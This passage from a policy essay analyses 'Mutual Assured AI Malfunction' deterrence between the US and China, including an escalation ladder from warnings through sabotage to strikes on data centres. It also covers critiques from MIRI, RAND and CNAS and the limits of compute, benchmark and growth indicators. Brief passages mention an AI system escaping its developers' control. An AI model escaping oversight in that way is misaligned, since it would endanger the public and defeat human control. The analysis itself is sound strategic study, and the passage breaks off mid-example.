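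Other states would then have reason to fear both domination and a runaway system, so a trailing state could decide to stop the project without working out which was more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but worry more about the pace of invention than about any particular weapon. They doubt that Russia, for example, would believe an American promise of restraint.

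Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that stopping a rival's project would be fairly easy. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the best chips come from fragile supply chains. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research. They call MAIM the default because they think a state that bids for dominance should already expect sabotage, even without a treaty or an announced threat.

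The name MAIM refers to both a forecast and a policy, which causes confusion. Oscar Delaney of IAPS treats it as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize the policy. They describe the default as "unstructured preemption" and want to turn it into a more stable kind of deterrence. The forecast could come true and the policy still fail completely if states kept attacking each other's laboratories and nobody became more cautious.

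Both the forecast and the policy rest on reasoning about what states would or should do. MIRI asks why governments have not already gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. Perhaps the systems they would fear are still too far off, or they have secretly sabotaged each other, or leaders are more tolerant than the theory predicts. These explanations imply very different thresholds, and an outsider cannot easily tell them apart.

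### Keeping sabotage under control

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the default to stay stable on its own. They want rival governments to tell each other what steps they would take against which kinds of AI project, and in what order, so that neither side mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments would tie their threats to concrete security interests and keep revising their red lines through talks. They would also get better at disrupting AI projects with cyberattacks, which should give them less reason to bomb those projects.

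Under the proposal, states would also leave their largest AI projects open to attack. Rivals would see a data centre that nobody could sabotage as a sign that its owner planned to dominate them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar reasoning about missile defences in the 1972 ABM Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues would put big data centres far from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

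Inspections would eventually replace some spying. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to verify where chips are. They expect states to accept these measures only under pressure, which they think the threat of sabotage could supply. Deterrence might then lead to enforceable agreements.

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which a state that launches a nuclear attack can expect one in return. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to disable a rival's AI system before the rival finishes it. Hendrycks and Khoja find a closer parallel in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM can hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can build a regime that is easier to verify.

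### From a warning to a war

The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five rungs, starting with espionage. A government would probably try milder measures too, so the table adds warnings, sanctions and export bans below those five rungs. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss export controls, but under nonproliferation, the effort to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

| Rung | What the worried state does | What changes at this point |
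|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the rival which AI work it will not accept | The state puts its reputation at stake |
| Sanctions | Restricts business with the organisations involved | Both sides start to lose money |
| Export ban | Withholds chips, equipment or materials | The rival's AI work may slow down |
| Espionage | Secretly finds out what the rival is building | The state intrudes on the rival's project |
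| Covert sabotage | Secretly damages the project | The intruder now does harm |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts the project in a way the rival can see | The rival comes under pressure to respond |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroys facilities by military force | People may die, and the two states may be at war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | The conflict has no obvious limit |

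A warning is easy to issue and lets the rival comply before anyone is hurt. But it has to name something both sides can recognise, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too empty to influence that rival.

Sanctions and export bans harm a rival openly but without force. A ban on chip exports may also slow the shift in power, which by Powell's reasoning should make war less likely. But the ban can take years to work, and the target may see it as part of a bid for dominance. A trailing state can use these measures only if the leader depends on something the trailing state sells.

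A government can learn from espionage what it has to fear and what it would have to attack. Intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, so a captured spy reveals almost nothing about how alarmed the other side is. Spying can also make the higher rungs unnecessary, because a state that has stolen the leader's best model is no longer so far behind.

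Covert sabotage is attractive because a secret attack creates no public demand for revenge. But secrecy also makes it a poor warning. If American engineers mistook Chinese sabotage for an ordinary fault, they would learn nothing about Beijing's limits and would try again. Washington might also retaliate against China for an accident that engineers mistook for sabotage.

An overt cyberattack sends a much clearer message, but its consequences are harder to control. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they would use nuclear force in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A data centre may share a power grid with a city, so an attempt to cut the data centre's power could look like an attack on the city.

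Military strikes would do more lasting damage than cyberattacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough. If cyberattacks failed, a government would have to choose between tolerating the project and bombing the territory of a state that might have nuclear weapons. The step from overt cyberattack to military strike is therefore probably the largest on the ladder, and leaders would have good reason to stop before taking it.

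MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the rival worse off even if the project succeeds. Sabotaging a training run is denial. Escalating to wider hostilities, such as blockading a port over the training run, would change the purpose of the threat to punishment. Analysts often consider denial more stable, provided that it works.

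A ladder gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a small step is enough, but climbing it takes time. Suppose a government needs a month to try each of the five original rungs and judge the result. It can try them all if the recursion it fears would take a year, but if the recursion would take three months, it has to skip rungs or act before it is sure that anything is wrong. The two governments may also disagree about the order of the rungs. Beijing might consider a chip ban that cripples its whole industry more hostile than a cyberattack that delays one model.

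### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on work such as *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND.

A red line works only if a state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing it. Hendrycks would draw the line at fully automated AI research, but AI could take over the research gradually. MIRI compares this with salami slicing, where an aggressor takes territory in pieces too small to justify a war. A company could also approach the line unintentionally, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research. The line is also very close to the danger, because a fleet of AI systems could switch from writing ordinary software to designing a cyberweapon within a week.

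A state that threatens sabotage must be able to tell when its rival has crossed the line. This is hard to do from a distance, because even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training has finished. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI finds this circular because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as the rival's other industries, but this would be blackmail and the rival would probably resist.

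The red line must also be clear to the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues list sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities alongside automated research, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask which of these would bring an attack. This condition is probably the easiest to meet, because governments can tell each other where the line is.

The fourth condition is that the threatening state can do what it threatens. MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a large AI programme. Developers could restart a sabotaged training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and a country's AI chips are spread among many sites and owners. According to the essay, the American and Chinese teams in tabletop exercises commonly sabotage each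 other covertly, and both carry on more slowly. These exercises are a small sample of invented crises, but they also suggest that sabotage would slow an AI programme without stopping it.

The threatening state must also be willing to act despite the harm to itself. A government would risk little by secretly disrupting a training run and a great deal by bombing a data centre. MIRI thinks a ladder could help, since a state that had already taken several smaller steps would look more determined.

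The sixth condition is that the threatened harm outweighs what the rival hopes to gain. Suppose a government values winning the race to superintelligence at 100, spends 5 on its project and has a 20 percent chance of success. The project's expected value is 20 − 5 = 15. If sabotage halves the chance of success, the expected value is still 10 − 5 = 5, so the government continues. Sabotage would have to push the chance below 5 percent to make the expected value negative. For this reason, MIRI argues that a threat only to delay the project would be too weak, and that MAIM would shift towards punishment.

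This may underrate how much delay matters when the race is close. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by nine, it ends up three months behind, and its chance of winning may fall by much more than half. The effect disappears if the two sides sabotage each other equally.

Finally, the rival must respond to incentives. MIRI thinks this partly favours MAIM, because cautious leaders might refuse to risk a huge investment on a project that others will probably wreck, even if the average result looks good. But fear could lead the same leaders to go ahead, and they may be reluctant to restrain private companies that seem to be their best chance of winning. MIRI also doubts that either Beijing or Washington would accept second place.

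The essay instead proposes a much earlier red line, at advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A chip factory is easier to watch than an algorithm, and a state that acted at this point would have years to spare, though other benefits of AI would arrive later. MIRI's line makes monitoring and denial easier, but it makes a state's willingness to act less credible. A president would have to threaten a nuclear power over factories that also supply hospitals and banks, long before anyone had built a dangerous system. Both countries also already have large data centres, so a strict version of this line would require them to close some, and it is usually harder to make a state give up something it has than to persuade it not to build it.

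### How well the defence holds up

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several critics in September 2025. Peter Wildeford and Delaney had doubted that any state could gain a decisive lead, because China and the United States were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a recursion could make a small lead enormous, and that states cannot stake their security on AI companies being wrong about this. They quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI on how much AI could speed up research. Such statements are a good reason for a government to prepare, but they are weaker evidence that a decisive lead will appear, since both men run companies that benefit if investors believe them.

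The reply is also in some tension with the answer to David Abecassis, who warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. MAIM therefore works only if a recursion is too fast for rivals to match but slow enough for them to detect and disrupt. If rivals need two months to detect and sabotage a recursion and a year to match it, a six-month recursion meets both conditions. A six-week recursion would be over before they could act, and a three-year one would give them time to catch up without sabotage.

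Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis suspect that governments may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that spies and military hackers routinely prepare against rivals' technology, and that many American analysts already understand the stakes. This is a convincing answer for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. It is much weaker evidence about whether a president would order an overt attack, because the people who prepare an operation are not the people who authorise it. Hendrycks and Khoja also tell readers to assume that Chinese analysts are equally alert. CNAS, however, found that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

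Wildeford and Delaney also objected that MAIM lacks MAD's reliable retaliation and that a victim of sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, correctly, that sabotage can stop a project without any retaliation, and that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing its source. But this only half answers the objection, because they also want each step on the ladder to communicate growing alarm. If an attack is anonymous, Washington cannot tell whose alarm is growing or what would calm it.

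The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold worries that rivals may see too little of each other's work, and that a sudden jump in capability could catch them off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree but say any race to superintelligence has this problem. They are right, but MAIM relies on timely sabotage, so it suffers more from poor visibility than a regime that does not, for the reason Debs and Monteiro gave about attacks on suspicion. Inspections would help if states accepted them, which raises MIRI's circular problem again. Hendrycks and Khoja's best solution is to start with vague red lines and sharpen them through talks, so that inspection and threats develop together. This could work over several quiet years but is not much use to states already in a crisis.

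Mazarr, Karl Mueller and Iskander Rehman of RAND see no obvious threshold at which a state should act and doubt that its threats would be credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as a "hyperactive" version of MAD because the danger of pre-emptive action would be constant.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise thresholds. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. Courts manage with words like "reasonable". These examples show that not every red line must be exact, but they don't quite fit AI. A state that blacks out a city knows it has attacked someone, whereas a company might start a recursion while trying to build a better programming tool. Courts also have judges to settle disagreements about what is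 reasonable, and Beijing and Washington have no judge to settle theirs.

On credibility, the reply deals mainly with whether states can sabotage AI projects, rather than whether they would dare to. Hendrycks and Khoja do not solve the problem that the most credible threats on the ladder may be the least effective. A rival can easily believe a threat of covert sabotage, but covert sabotage may only delay the project. Large-scale bombing might stop it, but a rival would find that threat much harder to believe.

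Rehman and his colleagues also argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful against a rival that refused to stop, because the threat would make the rival spend money on protection and might steer it towards safer methods. This is their most persuasive reply, but it answers the objection only if states can separate dangerous projects from acceptable ones. A company that could keep its ordinary AI business by giving up automated research would then have something to lose by continuing.

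Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival which fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. This inference is dangerous because a state might fortify a data centre either to help it dominate the world or to protect itself from theft and the sabotage that MAIM proposes. The same ambiguity weakens their answer to Rehman's complaint that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They call it self-defence against a bid for total power, but each government would say this about its own sabotage and deny making such a bid.

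### Planning to stop China

*Superpowers and AGI*, a study by the former White House official Jacob Stokes that CNAS published in August 2026, examines similar choices from the American side. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and considers what Beijing and Washington would do in four phases: while both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to achieve it, when only one has it, and when both do. A rival would have most reason to intervene in the second and third phases. CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival, so a government might never know when it had to decide.

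The study's recommendations begin with measures well short of force. It calls for Washington to open diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies, keep American technology from helping Chinese AI, and track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI if China develops it first. Stokes also wants Washington to rehearse the intervention, and wants agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence would justify it.

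The possible interventions range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes's suggestion that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He describes missile and bomb strikes as the final option, the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Planners would have to choose targets and weapons while considering whether the strikes could start a general war. These options are close to the upper part of the MAIM ladder, but Stokes examines them as options and does not claim that threatening them would keep the peace.

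News coverage made the study sound more certain and one-sided than it is. TechRadar wrote that it suggests AGI is inevitable, but the study supposes AGI rather than forecasting it. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on how a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI, and assumes the laggard is the United States. The reasoning applies equally to China, which is behind today. An American planner who expects sabotage of Chinese AGI to go largely unpunished should consider whether Beijing expects the same about sabotage of American AGI.

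The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and said the meaning of strikes on Chinese data centres "needs no elaboration". It also warned that people who move between CNAS and the government could carry an extreme idea into official policy.

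The angry Global Times editorial is mainly useful as evidence of how a proposal to plan for intervention can look to the other side. Stokes wants Washington to think through a dangerous choice before it has to make one, while the Global Times presents the study as proof that American containment of Chinese technology is turning into "fantasies of force". The editorial is not a statement of Chinese nuclear policy, and although it shows what China would resent, it doesn't indicate how far ahead American AI would have to be before China itself considered sabotage.

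### Riding out the race

RAND's Frelinger and Mueller, who is also one of MAIM's critics, proposed a different approach called AGI Rideout in April 2026. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's military uses of AI, which may change quickly. It would not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible.

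This is still deterrence, but it relies on making aggression unrewarding. An enemy gains less by attacking an industry that can recover, and a country with good counters has less to fear from a rival's new weapons. In the threshold model, effective counters would lower p2, the rival's future chance of winning a war, so the country would have less reason to attack first. It is less obvious how counters would help against an AI system that had escaped its developers' control.

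MAIM and Rideout give opposite advice about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want rival projects to remain vulnerable, because a state that can still sabotage its rival may not feel driven to anything worse. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems. Frelinger and Mueller, like Burdette and Demelash, argue that vulnerability invites attack. Which side is right depends on what a frightened government would do once sabotage no longer worked. Protecting projects makes everyone safer if that government would give up, but could make the crisis worse if it would turn to missiles.

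Resilience seems the better strategy for now, because a government is more likely to give up than escalate while the danger is distant and the next rung is war with a nuclear power. That could change if a rival seemed months away from superintelligence. Rideout also has a practical advantage, because Washington can begin most of the work without knowing how close China is to AGI, whereas a government that relies on threats of sabotage has to find that out.

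## What compute, capability and economic indicators can show

A government that wants to know how close its rival is to AGI can count the rival's chips, test its models and track its economy. Chip counts should give the earliest warning and growth figures the latest. Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger, but a rival can withhold its best models.

### Seeing a rival's computing power

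A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it covers a lot of ground and can need as much electricity as a city. It usually takes a year or more to build, so satellites can photograph it long before a company trains anything there. An analyst who knows its power supply can estimate how much computing it could do. A site that draws 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, can run about 700,000 chips if each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about right for Nvidia's H100 from 2022, the site performs about 2.5 × 10^25 operations a day.

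Satellite images cannot show what a site's chips are working on, so they indicate only what the site could do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service.

The number of data centres in a country can also be a misleading guide to its AI capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* calls it an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia rent computing power to Chinese companies. A count of data centres in China would miss this capacity, and a state that wanted to bomb it would have to attack a third country. According to MeriTalk, the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but many presumably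 have little to do with advanced AI.

A chip count is useful only if the analyst knows which chips it includes. By Tom's Hardware's figures, one Nvidia Rubin R200 can do as much low-precision arithmetic as 25 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DTs. A Chinese order for 100,000 of the Huawei chips would therefore add about as much low-precision capacity as 4,000 R200s, though the size of the order would sound alarming.

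### The legal lines

Two amounts of training compute already have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models above 10^26 operations to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold to define frontier models.

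Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can calculate it before training ends, so a small company can tell without paying for expensive tests that the rules don't apply to it. They did not intend these thresholds to compare countries or to mark the point where a model becomes a weapon. The 1-gigawatt site in the example would pass the European threshold in about ten hours and the American one in about four days.

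Existing models also show that these thresholds would work badly as warnings. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so OpenAI had passed the European threshold more than a year before the AI Act came into force. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that shocked financial markets in January 2025, took only about 4 × 10^24, which is below that threshold. GPT-5 was the strongest model in Epoch's data at its release in August 2025, but Epoch's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25, which it labels speculative, would put GPT-5 below the American threshold.

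### More compute, worse model

Epoch's researchers judged in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have got more from teaching a smaller model to reason than from building a bigger one. A rival relying on record-breaking training runs as the sign of progress would have missed the better model.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, and the two scored about the same.

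Outsiders are also losing the information they need to estimate training compute. The usual method is to multiply a model's active parameters (the adjustable values it uses at each step) by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it was trained on, and then by 6. DeepSeek published both numbers for its V3 model, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset sizes, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Epoch lists the training compute of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, as unknown, and there appears to be no public estimate for the closed models of 2026.

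Compute still matters over the long run. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP estimates this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese laboratories make up half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

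A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months of lead. If the relationship holds, raising the American advantage to 32 to 1 would add only about three months. If China had set its threshold at a tenfold American advantage in computing power, the United States would already have crossed it by IFP's estimate. China is not known to have used force, so the ratio has so far been a poor guide to what it will tolerate.

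The lead can also grow without extra chips or inventions. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely through distillation, theft or copying proven techniques. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Anthropic says new safeguards may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards worked, the gap could double in a year of ordinary American progress. Beijing might then think the United States was rapidly pulling ahead, even though Washington would see the safeguards as a way to stop theft.

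### How far ahead the United States is

Analysts measure the gap in months by taking a Chinese model and checking how much earlier an American model reached the same level. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scored 144 on the Epoch index. Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it four months later, in July, with 145. In data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14.

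Most estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying in June that the lead was six to nine months. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models matched American ones from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On cyber tasks alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

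These differences are too small to mean much. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145 on the Epoch index, but the true value could plausibly be from 143 to 147. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 an 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models corresponded to about four months. At that rate, the four-point range for Kimi alone corresponds to about two months. A state that would tolerate a six-month lead but not an eight-month one could not reliably tell them apart using the index.

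Other reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 percent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one. A 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answers about 56 times in 100. The percentage has no such meaning, because adding a thousand points to every score would shrink it without changing how often people prefer each model. These preferences are also weak evidence of which model could break into a power grid.

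In October 2026 the gap between US and Chinese models seemed to shrink by one measure and grow by another. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described a gap of about 3 percent as the lowest on record. Later that month the testing company Artificial Analysis changed its main index so that 60 percent of it came from tests that were private or had hidden answers. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the leader's margin over the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12. The models had not changed, but developers could no longer prepare as well for the questions. Tom's Hardware later gave scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro,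 and suggested that the gap might now reach nine months.

The private tests are probably the better guide, because companies cannot train on them and they include harder work. When two models can answer nearly everything in an old test, their scores converge even if one is far better at something the test leaves out. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every generation of models with one set of benchmarks for a similar reason, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. But leaders may not see the private test results, or may see them misreported. Tom's Hardware, for instance, presented Barry's result about cyber skills as a gap in overall intelligence.

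### Sudden jumps and hidden models

AI scores on a test can also rise from near zero to near the maximum before a government has decided what they mean. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5 percent at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 63 percent in September. The foundation also tested Astra the same day with different supporting software, and the model scored 99.9 percent. A state with a threshold at 80 percent would have had less than six months' notice, and would then have had to decide which of Astra's two results counted.

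METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A government might reasonably worry about AI that can do a month of research alone, but it could not yet use METR's tests to find out whether a rival had such a system.

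Both organisations can test only the models they have access to. ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to the American lead. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking still scored slightly below o3 that November, which put China at least six months behind counting from o3's release and at least ten counting from its announcement.

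This leaves the two governments with unequal views of each other's models. American officials can download many of China's best models and test them in private, but Chinese officials cannot do this with closed American models. Axios reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still awaiting release in June 2026 while the Trump administration debated how it should happen. China may make up for some of this by spying, since American laboratories are much easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, according to AI Frontiers. The American view could also get worse, as Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba has not released the weights of its large Qwen 4 model.

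If Rendall and colleagues are right, states would be especially likely to risk war over an intelligence explosion. The obvious sign of one would be AI doing most of the work of AI research. That capability is also the least visible, and the only figures on it come from the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". CNAS (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax claims its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

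Rivals would find it hard to interpret companies' claims about how much of their work is led by AI. A company may call a task AI-led because a model wrote most of the code, even though a person chose the question and rejected several bad answers. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate when they are seeking investment, and would have reasons to stop publishing figures if they thought the figures might provoke sabotage. A sudden end to such announcements might therefore be a worse sign than a high figure, although it could equally be the result of cautious legal advice.

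### What the systems can do, regardless of who is ahead

Because rankings are unstable, a government might prefer to ignore them. In *Red Lines*, a study for CNAS, Remler (2026) argues that Washington should judge Chinese AI by what it can do, not by how far behind it is. A Chinese system that could run a cyber campaign by itself would threaten the United States even if an American system were better. Remler also thinks rankings lead to bad policy, because officials become complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

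Cyber operations are his clearest example. In April 2026 the best American models were pulling away from the Chinese ones on CyBench, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, but the Chinese scores were also rising towards the level where a model can carry out several stages of an attack without help. Remler writes that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking could handle simple security testing but needed a person to guide them through complex attacks, whereas GPT-5 could do some of the work of a mid-level operator. He expected Chinese systems to reach that threshold sometime in 2026.

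Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. GPT-5 was already more than ten months old when GLM-5.3 appeared, so the Chinese model had presumably surpassed GPT-5. If so, Chinese AI has crossed one of Remler's thresholds, but the United States is not known to have considered this a reason for force.

Despite the title, Remler's lines come without any threat to China, so they are thresholds for concern and not red lines in the deterrence theorists' sense. He wants the Commerce Department to publish security assessments within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release, and the Energy Department to run classified tests. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three such assessments, each weeks or months late. An absolute threshold is not much use as a warning if nobody checks whether a model has crossed it until the model has spread around the world.

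Absolute thresholds are also harder to separate from relative ones than Remler suggests. He uses American models to explain what Chinese scores mean, because independent tests of Chinese systems are scarce. His cyber thresholds are approximate, and the same model can score higher with better supporting software. The danger from a hacking system also depends on the target's defences. A Chinese model that finds a hundred flaws is less of a threat if an American model has already found and fixed ninety of them, so a government that ignored its own AI would misjudge the risk.

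Tests of biological knowledge are also hard to interpret, because a good score on laboratory questions does not mean that someone can use the model to make a weapon. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, on which human experts average 22.6 percent. It would have crossed a line set at beating human virologists, but Remler admits that it is unclear how far these abilities increase the risk of misuse. The risk also depends on safeguards, which can change from one version to the next. Tencent's Hunyuan models went from refusing 98 percent of harmful biological questions on one benchmark to refusing 6 percent, before later versions improved.

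Remler's view of China also depends heavily on who would control the AI. He argues that the most serious risks come from the Communist Party, which can require any Chinese company to help the state. That worry is reasonable, but it means that capability alone does not set his threshold. The same model in Canada would not alarm him nearly as much. Chinese analysts could apply the same reasoning to the United States. Since American models reached each of these levels first, Beijing would have had cause for alarm earlier than Washington.

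His approach works best where a capability, such as finding missile submarines, is dangerous whatever the other side has. For most other military uses, a government needs to know what the rival's system can do and how long its own response would take. A six-month lead in drones, for example, may be intolerable if a defence takes five years to build, but only unpleasant if it takes three months.

### Growth that compounds

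Economic thresholds seem easier to use because governments already publish growth figures. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AI raises growth in one while the other keeps growing at 3 percent a year. The table shows the size of the faster economy as a multiple of the slower one.

| Growth of the leading economy | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
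| 10% a year | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.9 |
| 30% a year | 1.26 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 |

The ten-year figure for the first row is (1.10 ÷ 1.03)^10, or about 1.9, so at 10 percent growth the leader takes more than ten years to double its relative size. This change is serious but slow. The trailing state has little more to fear each year than it had the year before, and it can form alliances, buy weapons or speed up its own AI. In the threshold model, war is already pointless if the shift takes four years, so 10 percent growth would probably be too gradual to provoke force.

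At 30 percent annual growth, the leader's economy doubles in size relative to its rival's in three years and is ten times as large after ten. No large country has ever grown this fast for long, and statisticians would at first suspect a mistake or a brief boom. If they needed two years of data to be sure, the warning might well come too late, because the leader's economy would already be 59 percent larger than its rival's and the leader might have started turning some of that output into missiles and drones. AI also seems unlikely to cause such growth without first showing up in capability tests, so a trailing state would probably have had to decide before the growth figures arrived.

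Growth could still indirectly make a war more likely. A leader who had dismissed AGI as hype might change his mind after seeing a rival's factories double their output. He would then think it more likely that a larger shift in power was coming, even if he could tolerate the growth so far.

Investment and revenue shift earlier than output. The Next Web reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese AI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, so which country appears to lead depends on the measure. The investment figures also omit much of the Chinese state's spending, and they reflect investors' hopes more than AI's capabilities.

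### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a government combines all these signs into a single alarm, much as Soviet intelligence once fed signs of American strength into a computer model. Before looking at the evidence, the government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead. The alarm goes off 80 percent of the time when the rival is about to gain such a lead, and 20 percent of the time when it is not.

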